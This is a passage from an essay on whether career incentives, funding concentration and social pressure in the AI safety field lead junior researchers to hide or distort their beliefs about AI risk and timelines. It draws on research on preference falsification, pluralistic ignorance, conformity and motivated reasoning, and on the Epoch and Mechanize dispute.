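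Employers can also reward an opinion because it suits them. In Hong and Kubik's *Analyzing the Analysts*, analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers than equally accurate colleagues. Accuracy mattered less to an analyst's career, and optimism more, when her own firm was helping to sell the company's shares. The same was true across the profession during the stock market boom. An AI safety organisation that raises money by warning of danger, or an AI company that raises it by promising progress, could similarly reward staff whose views help it raise money, though nobody has measured this.

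Some junior researchers have a reason to be bold. Yin and Zhang, in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, used data from 1991 to 2007 and found that analysts who were behind partway through a year's competition were more likely than the leaders to make bolder forecasts during the rest of the year. The effect was stronger among inexperienced analysts. Similarly, a fellow who doesn't expect a good reference may have little to lose by writing a provocative post.

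### When a leading scientist dies

A senior figure may also discourage other approaches without getting anyone fired. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what happened to fields in the life sciences after an eminent researcher died unexpectedly early. According to the summary in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024), the researcher's regular collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the researcher published notably more. These newcomers drew on different scientific ideas, and their papers were cited unusually often.

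The outsiders had good work to offer, but something kept them from offering it while the star was alive. Perhaps they feared the star or the star's friends. They may also have thought that the star would beat them to the best results, or that nobody would read a rival approach. The difference between these explanations matters for AI safety because a student who avoids a mentor's subject for fear of a bad review needs protection, while one who avoids it because the mentor is better at it may be making a sensible choice.

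Duede and Evans argue that scientists need to share methods and training to trust each other's work, but that the more they share, the less their agreement proves. A mentor's former fellows might honestly confirm the mentor's results for years because they all learned to run the experiment the same way.

### How far this applies to AI safety

Disagreeing would most hurt a junior researcher's prospects in a field with one employer, where mentors choose who gets hired and nobody ever finds out who was right. AI safety is a bit like this. Coefficient Giving's lead as a funder is shrinking, but it still accounts for about 63% of the combined giving projected for 2026 from itself, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation.

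Having several funders protects a dissenter only if they judge independently. Suppose three funders would each support an unusual project 30% of the time. If they decide separately, the project has a 66% chance of getting money from at least one. If they all follow the same adviser, it has a 30% chance. In an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd explained that MATS built its mentor selection committee from the experts whom Coefficient Giving consulted or would consult, to reproduce the funder's decisions and improve on them. Kidd denied that the funder controls the programme's choices, and said that MATS has not consulted it about mentors for at least two and a half years. But if both organisations trust the same experts, they can reject the same people without talking to each other.

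Kidd also said that other funders look for gaps Coefficient Giving has left and have a very hard time finding any. That could mean Coefficient Giving already funds nearly everything good, including good work by people it disagrees with, or that the other funders have similar ideas about what is good. Kidd has seen many of these decisions closely, but also runs a programme that Coefficient Giving pays for.

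References are another bottleneck. Kidd thinks MATS alumni succeed partly because they leave with references from top researchers, who are often also the field's top strategic advisers. A fellow who annoys her mentor may therefore be annoying the person a funder will ask about her next project. But if a respected mentor tells a funder that she is excellent, though wrong about timelines, the funder will probably worry less about her views on timelines.

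How easily a junior researcher's work can be checked depends on the subject. A mentor can run a fellow's code, and a forecast about next year's benchmarks will soon be right or wrong. But a risk estimate may never be checked in a way that helps the person who gave it. If Hanna says 10% and the mentor says 30%, both estimates are consistent with nothing terrible happening. By Prendergast's logic, the pressure to guess the mentor's number should be strongest for risk estimates and weaker for experimental work. MATS mentors' preference for applicants who rank AI risks in the standard order is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

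Disagreement can also help a newcomer. One reader of *Why Yes Men* replied that disagreeing with management was more fashionable than agreeing where they had worked, perhaps because engineers like to look cleverer than their bosses. AI safety has many such people. Open Philanthropy's prizes for sceptical essays show that a funder can reward well-argued dissent in public, though winning one is different from getting a job where you would disagree with your manager every day.

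Junior researchers have less to lose by disagreeing if they can find work outside the field. If the fellow in the earlier example could easily do so, her loss from being punished might be 5 instead of 10, and she would speak up as long as she thought the chance of punishment was below 20%. A good machine-learning engineer can probably find other work easily. Someone who has spent three years organising student groups may find it harder, because fewer employers outside the field want that experience. But if unhappy engineers leave quietly, the juniors who stay never hear their arguments.

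Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that some junior people in AI safety are penalized for unusual opinions, and more heavily than senior people are. It gives no reason to expect a large penalty everywhere. In Marcelino's data, which cover a profession with much better records than AI safety, boldness made only a small difference to careers.

### The Epoch and Mechanize dispute

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures and forecasts AI progress, to found Mechanize. They planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data that would let AI automate the whole economy. Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch, and many effective altruists were dismayed that former Epoch staff now wanted to speed AI up.

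All three founders had openly doubted the standard arguments about AI risk for some time, Barnett especially. They held those opinions while working at Epoch, whose research was useful even to people who disagreed with them. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, pointed out that *AI 2027* relied heavily on Epoch's work, though he didn't share that scenario's outlook. So at least in this case, people sceptical about AI risk could have good jobs and influence in the field, and the loudest objections came when they acted on their scepticism.

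Some objections were about conduct and would have made sense whatever the founders believed. Critics asked whether Mechanize would use tests that Epoch had developed with donors' money, and whether it would have to pay for them. They also asked whether Epoch owed donors anything if its views had changed since it raised the money. In early 2023 it had sought funding to last until September 2025. A defender answered that the donors had received the research they paid for. Sevilla said that he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI risk, and had become more sceptical as he learned more. Requiring researchers to return a grant whenever they reached an unwelcome conclusion would make their funding depend on what they concluded.

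Other criticism was harder to separate from opinion, as is also the case with the OpenAI dismissals. One participant wanted the community to stay open to arguments that the risk is low, but to condemn people who act on such arguments with unreasonable confidence and probably do damage. The distinction is sensible, but someone has to decide how much confidence is unreasonable, and people who think the risk is high will usually set the limit lower. Another participant said that breaking a specific promise would be wrong whether it sped AI up or slowed it down, but had seen no convincing evidence that one was broken and suspected that people were angry mainly because of the side the founders had taken.

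The reaction to Sevilla somewhat supports that suspicion. He stayed at Epoch, but people criticised him for saying that he favoured faster AI development partly so that his family and friends could benefit. Some said he was putting the people he loved ahead of everyone else, which effective altruists are supposed to avoid. A defender replied that nobody would have complained about him loving his family if he had held different views about AI risk. Plenty of people say they work on AI safety to protect their children. The cases differ because critics thought Sevilla was accepting a danger to everyone else for his family's sake. But if people condemn this motive only in those who favour faster development, they are partly judging the opinion.

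None of this shows that the founders' careers suffered. They were already well known and had investors, one of whom defended them in the discussion. A student with the same opinions and no investors might have a harder time, especially if employers learn the wrong lesson from the dispute. Some people responded that organisations should hire for value alignment, and that funders should consider an organisation's general outlook as well as the project it proposes. Suppose one sceptic in five would eventually leave to do something the employer considers harmful, compared with one in fifty other applicants. An employer who can't tell which sceptics would do this may turn them all away, including the four in five who would have stayed and argued.

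## Whether people say what they believe, and know what others believe

A junior researcher who expects employers to reject sceptics can keep quiet about her doubts, or pretend not to have any. If many people do the same, nobody can tell how many sceptics there are, and each sceptic may think she is the only one.

### How silence passes for agreement

The economist Timur Kuran calls the pretence preference falsification. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, he defines it as choosing "a public preference that differs from one's private preference". The private preference is what the person would express without social pressure. Kuran was writing about preferences, but people can misstate their beliefs in the same way. Hanna does this if she thinks the risk is 10% and says 30%. To sound convincing, she also has to give reasons for 30% and leave out the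 objections she finds persuasive, so newcomers at the table hear a weaker case for 10% than she could have made.

Pluralistic ignorance is the mistake listeners then make about each other's beliefs. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, stresses that members of such a group are confidently wrong about what the group thinks, not merely unsure. An early example comes from Daniel Katz, who surveyed students at Syracuse University around 1930. Most White fraternity members told Katz that they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they thought most other members did object, and they consistently voted to keep minorities out.

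Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance reinforce each other. Hanna says 30% because she thinks everyone else believes it, and her answer helps convince the next person. People are bad at recognizing that others are pretending too. Confused students often don't ask questions in a lecture because they fear looking stupid, yet they assume that the other silent students have understood. Miller also describes an "illusion of transparency", in which people overestimate how much their feelings show. Hanna may think the others noticed her doubts when she hesitantly said "about 30%", even though they only heard the number.

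A small change can end this. Suppose ten fellows all privately think the risk is 10%, but only one of them, Priya, says so. The other nine say 30%, though each would switch to saying 10% if enough others already had. Two of them need to hear two people say it first, and the remaining seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine. Priya is only one person, so nobody switches, and a visitor would conclude that nine of the ten believe 30%. Then one of the fellows who needed two people becomes slightly bolder and needs only one. He joins Priya, which makes two, so the next fellow joins them, and so on until all ten say 10%, even though nobody's private estimate has changed.

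*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), published a few months before the Berlin Wall fell, uses similar reasoning to explain why revolutions come as a surprise. People who dislike a government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, so a minor event can bring down a regime that seemed unshakeable. But a sudden change in what people say doesn't reveal their private opinions either. Once 10% becomes the popular answer, someone who sincerely believes 30% has a reason to start saying 10%.

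### What AI safety researchers got wrong about each other

The most direct evidence about AI safety is in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The company, which does its own alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers in 2024. It recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. To encourage people to take part, it gave $40 to charity for each alignment researcher who had grant funding and each effective altruist who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

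Respondents first rated a series of statements phrased as "I think X" on a five-point scale. Later they rated the same statements rephrased as "I think the community believes X". If people know their community well, the average guess should be close to the average opinion. Individuals may still overestimate how similar others are to them, but those errors tend to cancel out across a group. A large gap between the two averages means that people tend to misjudge the community in the same direction.

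| Who answered | Subject | What they thought the community believed | What they believed themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | How promising work on AI risk is, from 1 to 5 | 4.43 on average | 3.84 on average |
| Effective altruists | Whether their movement's shift towards longtermism was good | More than 40% would agree | About 25% agreed |
| Alignment researchers | Whether AGI will arrive within five years | Most expect it | Most did not expect it |
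| Alignment researchers | Whether advancing AI and aligning it are mutually exclusive goals | They are | They are not |
| Alignment researchers | Which research directions are most promising | Close to the actual ranking | Evaluations of AI systems and interpretability came first |

Most of the effective altruists called work on AI risk somewhat promising, but they expected the others to call it very promising. As a group, they preferred global health and animal welfare.

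Part of that gap may come from who was in the sample. AE Studio asked people to predict the views of the effective altruism community as a whole, but it surveyed technical alignment researchers separately. Their enthusiasm would have raised the average, but hardly by enough to explain the whole gap. Even if every missing researcher had given AI risk the top score of 5, they would have to make up about half of the movement to raise the average from 3.84 to 4.43.

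The result on timelines matters more for junior researchers. In 2024, a newcomer who expected AGI in ten years would probably have thought she was in the minority, even though most of the alignment researchers in the survey also thought it was more than five years away. If she kept quiet to avoid standing out, she was hiding a common opinion. Respondents were also more optimistic about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives than they expected each other to be. In most of these errors, people overestimated how worried others were about AI.

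But the researchers judged the popularity of different research directions very accurately. They knew that their peers were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, and least excited about theoretical work. This may be because people can see which directions are popular from papers, job advertisements and mentors' project lists, but have to learn others' timelines from conversation and posts.

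AE Studio described the project as exploratory. The survey was advertised on LessWrong, so it misses people who avoid the site, some perhaps because they feel unwelcome there. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that most of the alignment researchers were under 30, and that only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. So the sample is useful for studying juniors, but many respondents had had little time to learn what their colleagues thought.

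The question about AGI also leaves room for misunderstanding. Someone who thinks AGI has a 35% chance of arriving within five years should disagree with the statement that she expects it by then. But if she often says over lunch that it could come that soon and that people should prepare, her colleagues may well remember her as someone who expects it.

AI has also advanced quickly since the survey. People have changed their forecasts, and the leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median date of 2033. Researchers who misjudged their peers in 2024 might be right if they gave the same answer today.

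### Why a misjudged majority doesn't prove fear

AE Studio did not ask whether anyone had hidden an opinion or was afraid to state one. Its results are what you would expect if people with longer timelines kept quiet, but they could easily have occurred without anyone hiding an opinion.

Suppose 30 out of 100 researchers expect AGI within five years. They find the subject urgent and each post about it five times a month, while the other 70 each post about it once a month. The 30 then write 150 of the 220 posts, or 68%. A newcomer who reads all the posts will conclude that about two thirds of researchers expect AGI within five years, even though everyone has posted honestly and as often as they liked.

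Now suppose all 100 would like to post once a month, but 56 of the 70 who expect AGI later say nothing because they fear for their careers. That leaves 30 posts from people who expect AGI within five years and 14 from people who expect it later, so 68% of the posts again favour the early date. The newcomer gets the same impression, and AE Studio would get the same survey results.

Psychologists have found real groups like the first one. A 1972 study at Vassar College, which Miller describes, found that students thought their peers were more liberal than they were. The researcher attributed this to a conspicuous minority of the most liberal students and staff. People who hold a group's characteristic opinion strongly are often the most willing to express it, and in AI safety that opinion is that AI is dangerous and coming soon. Effective altruists might also have judged the movement's priorities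 by where its money went. AE Studio points out that the distribution of funding was closer to respondents' predictions than to their own preferences.

The two explanations can also apply in sequence. A loud minority, honestly stating its views, may first lead others to believe wrongly that they are outnumbered, and those people may then start to hide their own views. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this a spiral of silence. At that point, meeting more people no longer helps, because the people you meet are pretending too.

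If some respondents shifted their answers towards what they thought was the consensus, the surveys would understate how much respondents misjudged each other's views. AE Studio removed names before publishing the data, but people used to giving the approved answer could still give it on an anonymous form.

### What students say when others may see it

Researchers can test whether people hide their views by comparing what they say in private with what they say in public. In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2024) did this with American college students and found that their public answers differed from their private ones and were less informative.

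In the first experiment, described in Braghieri's 2021 draft, students at the University of California, Santa Barbara rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed with statements on subjects such as removing Confederate statues, using people's preferred pronouns and paying reparations for slavery. Braghieri randomly assigned students to receive either a promise of complete anonymity or only hints that other participants might see their answers together with their names. Because the assignment was random, any consistent difference between the two groups' answers must come from the prospect of other participants seeing them.

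Answers in the public group were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the view that students on that campus considered more acceptable. This average shift was modest, equivalent to moving from the 50th to about the 59th percentile of the private group if the answers followed a bell curve. The shift was much larger among moderates and conservatives than among liberals. The gap between them and liberals was one and a half times as wide in private as in public, so the public answers made students appear to agree more than they did.

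Listeners can sometimes correct for shading. Suppose everyone at Hanna's fellowship adds 20 points to their risk estimate. A listener who knows this can subtract 20 to find what each fellow believes. But if half the fellows add 20 points and the others are honest, a fellow who says 30% might believe 10% or 30%, and the listener can't tell which. Braghieri calls this scrambling in an online appendix. Listeners also lose information through pooling, where fellows who believe 5%, 10% and 20% all give the same admired answer.

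Braghieri measured how much information was lost in practice by testing how well students' public and private answers predicted other facts about them, such as their demographic characteristics and their choices when something was at stake. In the 2021 draft, public answers carried 25% to 50% less of this information than private ones. After a further experiment at the University of California, San Diego, the published range was 30% to 50%, according to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university.

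In the first study, Braghieri also paid other students for accurate predictions of the results. Once they had seen the public answers, they guessed the average private answer quite well. But most did not realise that political ideology determined who shaded their answers most, and many wrongly guessed that being white or male did. They also greatly overestimated how much agreeing with certain statements in public revealed about a person's politics. In the later study, students tended to take their peers' public answers as sincere unless Braghieri drew attention to the pressure on those peers.

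A group can judge its average opinion fairly accurately while misjudging its individual members. A fellow might know that people at the table exaggerate a little without knowing that the person beside her privately estimates 5%.

### Silence among people who are hard to fire

If people hide their opinions mainly to protect their jobs, they should speak more freely once their jobs are secure. Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, found little sign that they do. They interviewed 41 scholars to identify research conclusions that people in the field treat as taboo, and chose ten, including that genes explain part of the racial gap in intelligence test scores and that transgender identity is sometimes a product of social influence. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 psychology professors at 133 leading American universities to take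 an anonymous survey, and 470 responded.

Professors rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that each of ten taboo conclusions was true, and how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs about it in settings such as a conference. Average reluctance ranged from 26 to 50 depending on the conclusion, and individual answers covered the whole scale. For nine of the ten conclusions, professors who thought the conclusion was true were more reluctant to speak than those who thought it was false. The exception was the claim that academia discriminates against Black people, which doubters were more reluctant to discuss. Someone who judged professional opinion from conference discussions would therefore overestimate how many professors reject the taboo conclusions.

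Professors with tenure, who are very hard to fire, had an average reluctance of 40.01, compared with 40.55 for those without tenure. The two groups were also about equally worried about every consequence that Clark and colleagues asked about, including dismissal, which neither group thought very likely. Professors most feared being attacked on social media, ostracised and called names, and tenure protects against none of these.

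This complicates the evidence from stock analysts and fund managers, whose conformity seems to weaken as their careers become more secure. A permanent job may free a researcher to make bolder forecasts without making her more willing to annoy her friends. That could matter a lot in the Bay Area, where AI safety researchers' friends, partners and colleagues are often the same people. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tenure, because the two groups also differ in age and much else, and a professor may have spent ten years being cautious in order to get tenure.

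The survey also suggests that professors overestimate the danger of being ostracised for sharing their views, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. They put the risk at 55 out of 100. But when Clark and colleagues asked whether they would support ostracising a scholar who gave a genetic or evolutionary explanation for certain differences between races or sexes, their average support was only 15.

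The two questions don't quite match, because the first asked about being ostracised by "some peers". Suppose one professor in ten would shun a colleague over an opinion. In a department of 20 others, there is an 88% chance that at least one would do so. A professor who fears being shunned could therefore be right, even though nearly all her colleagues oppose it. Clark and colleagues accept that either explanation could be correct. They also warn that only about 10% of the professors they invited replied, and that some of those may have disguised their views even on an anonymous form.

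### How much of this applies to beliefs about AI

The students in Santa Barbara shaded their answers under very mild pressure. The worst they had to fear was that other students would see their names. A fellow talking to her mentor has more to lose, because she may need a reference. But a student who gives an unpopular answer about race or gender may look like a bad person, while a fellow who gives an unpopular estimate of AI risk will usually just look badly informed. She can also earn respect by defending her estimate well, which is harder to do with an opinion that people find offensive. The pressure on her could therefore be stronger or weaker than the pressure on the students, so we can't use the figure of 0.24 standard deviations to estimate how far fellows shade their risk estimates.

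In AI safety, too, people whose views are furthest from the accepted answer probably have the most to hide, and listeners probably correct for this only partly. This would make a fellowship look more united than it is, and sceptics would have more trouble recognising each other than believers would.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that a survey by Movchan Agency found 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern. Figures from inside AI companies would be useful, but nobody should rely on this one unless the agency shows how many people it asked and how it recruited them.

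The accepted answer on AI also depends on the audience, so people can understate their estimates as well as overstate them. In August 2020, a researcher answering a survey of people working on AI alignment and long-term strategy felt uneasy about giving honest probabilities. The researcher was assigning 65% to things that, as far as the researcher knew, reputable effective altruists would give only 10%, and worried about making the community look weird. The researcher gave the honest figures anyway, but had twice unintentionally given unusually low chances of transformative AI within ten years to people whom a high number might put off, and noticed only afterwards.

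If many worried people understated their estimates of the risk in public, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than public statements do. In one anonymous survey in 2021, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI systems that don't do what people want was 30%, well above most of the figures that researchers had published under their own names. But another survey of a similar community at about the same time found a median of 10%, even though it asked about existential catastrophe from AI of any kind, which should have given a higher number.

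Together, the organisers found several possible reasons other than fear for the difference between their results. They had invited people from different organisations. In the first survey, 5 of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, where estimates are very high, compared with 1 of 43 in the second. The first survey let people write any number, while the second gave them a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. The organiser of the first survey also worked at MIRI and was known to be pessimistic, so some respondents may have given higher answers to suit him.

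## Whether social rewards change what people privately believe

Social rewards distort reasoning in the strict sense only when they change what someone privately believes. If Hanna believes the risk is 10% but says 30% at lunch, she misleads her listeners but not herself. She can still plan her career around 10% and recognise evidence that supports it. If the hope of approval makes her believe 30% when her evidence supports 10%, she will use the wrong number in every later decision that depends on it.

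### A franc for the right answer

The best-known experiments on conformity measured what people said. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers which of three lines matched a reference line. Each volunteer sat with six to eight of Asch's accomplices, who sometimes all gave the same wrong answer aloud. When they did, the volunteers answered wrongly 36.8% of the time.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 202 students in Bern. Each student sat with five accomplices, who gave the wrong answer in six of the ten rounds. Some students received only a flat fee, while others also earned a Swiss franc for every correct answer. When the accomplices answered wrongly, the students were wrong 33% of the time without the extra payment and 25% of the time with it. They made almost no mistakes when the accomplices answered correctly,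 so they could see the lines clearly.

The drop from 33% to 25% suggests that some unpaid students knew the right answer but went along with the group, though the money may also have made people look harder. A student who still gave up a franc to agree may have cared more about fitting in than about the franc, or may have decided that five people were more likely to be right than one.

Payment doesn't always reduce conformity, either. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues in which 90 people tried to identify a person they had seen. A $20 reward for the most accurate participants roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard, perhaps because people who wanted to be right relied more on each other. Forecasting AI is also hard, so a fellow who badly wants an accurate estimate may copy others more than a fellow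 who doesn't care about accuracy.

The students in Bern also answered five political questions aloud, such as whether Swiss trade unions should have more power. On that question, 72% said yes when the accomplices did, compared with 29% when the accomplices said no. Across the five questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points. But Franzen and Mader didn't ask the students again in private, so we can't tell whether they still held those opinions afterwards. The students were also among strangers, and may never have thought much about the questions before.

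According to *The effects of social feedback on private opinions*, Asch's results only partly answer his question of how other people's opinions affect ours. There is some evidence that this influence can last. Mallinson and Hatemi, in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, mention a study in which people's political attitudes stayed changed after they met a group that unanimously disagreed with them. In their own experiment, 38% of participants changed their opinion on a local issue after a group discussion, compared with 8% of those who only read information against their view. But the experiment had only 58 participants, and a discussion supplies new reasons as well as social pressure.

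### Debaters who came to believe their side

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) came much closer to measuring private belief, in a study of 473 people at four international debating competitions. The organisers announced a motion, such as one regretting the EU's introduction of free movement, and randomly assigned each team to argue for or against it. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up. They then answered a short survey, debated for about an hour, and answered a second one before they learned who had won.

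As in Braghieri's experiment, participants were assigned to sides at random, so any consistent difference between the two sides must come from having to argue. The debaters knew the assignment was random, so they couldn't take it as a hint about who was right.

The surveys measured belief in three ways. Debaters estimated the probability that certain statements were true, each of which would help one side if it were. One statement was that more than 35% of British people polled in 2018 thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Debaters also estimated how likely the side in favour of the motion was to win at least half of the other debates on it. Leaving out their own debate meant that confidence in their own speaking skills didn't affect the answer. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one whose cause favoured one side.

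For the two probability questions, Schwardmann and colleagues rewarded accuracy with a chance at a cash prize, usually €30 at the first two competitions and either €5 or €50 at the others. The closer the stated probability was to the truth, the better the chance of winning, so misreporting a belief lowered a debater's expected winnings. A debater who thought a statement was 70% likely to be true had a 79% chance of the prize if she said 70%, but only 75% if she exaggerated to 90%.

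| What debaters were judging | Gap between the two sides before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether facts that helped one side were true | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |
| Whether the side in favour would win the other debates | 5.9 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points |
| How to divide money between charities, on a nine-step scale | 0.1 of a step | 0.2 of a step |

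Fifteen minutes of preparation was enough to produce the first two gaps, but the charity gap was too small to rule out chance until after the debate. Schwardmann and colleagues found that both sides shifted about equally, so a gap of seven points means each side moved three or four. The apparent growth in the second gap is partly misleading, because only the two online competitions repeated that question after the debate, and their gap started at 6.9 points.

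Debating did not clearly undo the shift. Debaters could name more arguments for the other side afterwards than before, so they had been listening. Disagreement about the facts between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters also fell over the hour, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the shift toward the assigned positions lasted because people had to keep defending them. At the online competitions, the effect on factual beliefs was still about 80% of its original size at the end of the preliminary rounds on the second day, even though debaters had argued other motions since.

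Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no difference to the shift in factual beliefs. It may have reduced the shift in confidence, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell. More experienced debaters shifted less than half as much as the others in their factual beliefs, but just as much in their confidence. The judges at the online competitions predicted the bias fairly well, so people in debating show the bias even though they know it happens.

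These effects are moderate. The first two gaps were each about a quarter of a standard deviation, similar to the difference Braghieri found between students' public and private answers. Earlier laboratory studies had found effects about five times as large on average, possibly because researchers chose more divisive topics or published only striking results. The effect varied a lot by motion.

### From the debating hall to the application form

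A junior researcher often has to argue for a programme's premises. Hanna might write an application essay on why AI could cause human extinction, then introduce new students at her university to the subject. Like the debaters, she looks for arguments on one side, and she succeeds if she is persuasive. The debaters thought of nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other, and this imbalance accounted for about 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. Hanna could make the same mistake if she later judges the risk to be high because many arguments for it come to mind, forgetting that she spent an afternoon looking for them.

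If writing the essay moved Hanna as far as preparing for a debate moved each debater, she would go from 10% to about 13% or 14%, well short of 30%. The comparison is rough, since the debaters' average estimates were close to 50% and concerned different questions. The competitions also lasted only two days, so we don't know whether such shifts would accumulate or fade over the several applications she might write and the talk she might repeat every term.

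In some ways Hanna's position should produce a larger shift than debating does. She argues for the same conclusion all year, while a debater may switch topics within a day, and she may never face a skilled opponent. The people reading her application probably expect her to believe what she writes, which nobody expects of debaters. Schwardmann and colleagues found tentative evidence that debaters whose beliefs already matched their assigned side scored slightly better, so sincerity may help people persuade.

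But Hanna's situation also differs from a debater's. She chose to apply, probably because she was already worried, and the programme chose its premises because its staff believe them. She can reasonably count their opinion as evidence, which a debater can't do with a randomly assigned side. She also has weeks to read instead of 15 minutes to think, and she may find good evidence that her first estimate was too low. If the application asks for the best objection to her own argument, she also has to look for arguments on both sides.

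### Searching, checking and remembering

Hanna can also distort her beliefs when she reads and thinks alone. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguishes wanting an accurate conclusion from wanting a particular one. Kunda argues that people who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they find one. But they don't notice that their wish has guided the search, so they keep what Kunda calls an "illusion of objectivity".

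Wanting to believe something can influence people's beliefs by affecting what they remember. In Kunda's example, a student wants to believe she will do well academically, so she remembers more of her successes than her failures. Hanna might remember the forecasts that underestimated AI and forget the ones that overestimated it. She might also search for demonstrations of AI deception more often than for failed attempts to reproduce them.

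Uneven checking could have a large effect. Suppose Hanna reads six papers that support high risk and six that support low risk, all equally strong, and three in each set contain a serious mistake. She checks only the papers she hopes are wrong, finds the three bad ones for low risk and discards them. That leaves six papers for high risk and three for low risk. If she started with a 10% probability of high risk and each paper multiplies the odds of its conclusion by 1.5, her probability rises to 27%. It would have stayed at 10% if she had checked all twelve papers or none. She would feel that she had been careful, because every mistake she found was real.

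Wanting an answer therefore makes it much easier for Hanna to believe it, but only within limits. According to Kunda, people often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments for them are strong. A fellow can more easily talk himself into a higher risk estimate than into the belief that a program passed a test it plainly failed.

Kunda also reviews experiments in which people reasoned more carefully because they expected to justify their judgements to others. The expectation had this effect only if they had it before they saw the evidence. People in these experiments also had no reason to prefer one answer. A mentor who asks Hanna to defend her estimate may therefore make her more careful, but perhaps not if she already knows which answer the mentor wants.

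### When a belief pays

Social rewards might lead someone to believe even something frightening, such as that there is a 30% chance of human extinction. The philosopher Daniel Williams argues in *Socially adaptive belief* that people sometimes form beliefs according to how they unconsciously expect others to react, since others may reward an unfounded belief or punish a reasonable one. In Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), Williams describes two kinds of belief that can bring social rewards. Some are beliefs we gain from spreading, and others show which group we are loyal to. A student organiser, for example, gains from spreading alarm about AI if it brings in members.

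Hanna could get the same rewards by pretending to believe 30%, but pretending has problems that she would avoid by actually changing her mind. Joshi points out in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs* that people are fairly good at spotting insincerity. Saying one thing while believing another is also uncomfortable, and Hanna would have to keep track of who was listening.

Joshi expects rewards to affect belief most when being wrong does the believer almost no harm, other people care what she believes, and the evidence is too complicated to check easily. His main examples are political. A voter who is wrong about climate change will hardly alter the climate, but she may lose friends by disagreeing with them. Hanna's risk estimate fits these conditions well. If the true figure is 10% and she believes 30%, her error makes little difference to the world or to her, but her mentor may care a lot about her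 answer.

Joshi concludes that people should be less confident in beliefs that meet these conditions, not that the beliefs are false or that people should adopt the opposite ones. If Hanna's university supervisor rewards an estimate of 5%, she has the same reason to distrust that estimate.

But people can look biased when they are sensibly using what they already know. Williams (2023) sets out this objection in detail, then answers it, in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*. In many experiments, supporters of a political party judge a study more favourably when its result suits their side. Loyalty could explain this, but so could their existing beliefs. Supporters of different parties read different things and trust different people, and anyone should be more suspicious of a result that contradicts much of what they know. Similarly, if Hanna has read ten convincing papers showing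 that AI systems deceive, she might look harder for mistakes in a paper claiming they can't. She might also reasonably defer to her mentor because her mentor has usually been right.

The debating experiment avoids most of this problem. The debaters were assigned sides at random, so they had no trusted source to follow, and the two sides' earlier beliefs didn't differ on average. Their beliefs still shifted, but this doesn't prove that an unconscious wish was responsible. The debaters had just listed arguments for only one side and may have failed to allow for that. Schwardmann and colleagues accept that either explanation is possible.

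Williams concedes that much of the usual evidence about political bias is ambiguous, and thinks researchers should ask which theory best explains the whole pattern. He proposes that people who identify with a party unconsciously act as its press secretaries, looking for defensible interpretations that help their side. This would explain why people sometimes favour beliefs that distress them, which is hard to explain as wishful thinking. His proposal applies to Hanna only if she identifies with AI safety as a cause with rivals. Some members surely do, but others may treat it as an ordinary research field.

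### A fellow who stakes a career on short timelines

Joshi gives career choice as an example of a decision where people bear most of the consequences of their own mistakes, and so have a strong reason to want accurate beliefs. Ravi, another invented fellow, turns down a five-year doctorate for a one-year fellowship because he expects AGI by 2031. If AGI is twenty years away, the mistake loses him the doctorate but doesn't harm the friends who admired his short timelines.

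Suppose the fellowship leaves him better off by 10 if AGI arrives by 2031 and worse off by 10 if it doesn't, and his evidence supports a 40% chance that it will. On average, taking the fellowship leaves him worse off by 2. If approval is worth only 1 to him, he does better to believe the evidence and take the doctorate. But if approval, a strong reference and a likely job offer are together worth 3, he does better to believe in AGI by 2031, even after allowing for the risk to his career. The rewards come within months, whereas it may be ten years before he regrets passing up the doctorate.

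The consequences of error also protect Ravi's judgement only when the error would change his choice. If his evidence supports 60%, he should take the fellowship, and he would also take it if he believed 90%. The extra 30 points would do him no harm, so admiration for confident people could raise his estimate with little to stop it. Hanna's risk estimate is open to the same influence if she would choose the same job at 10% and at 30%.

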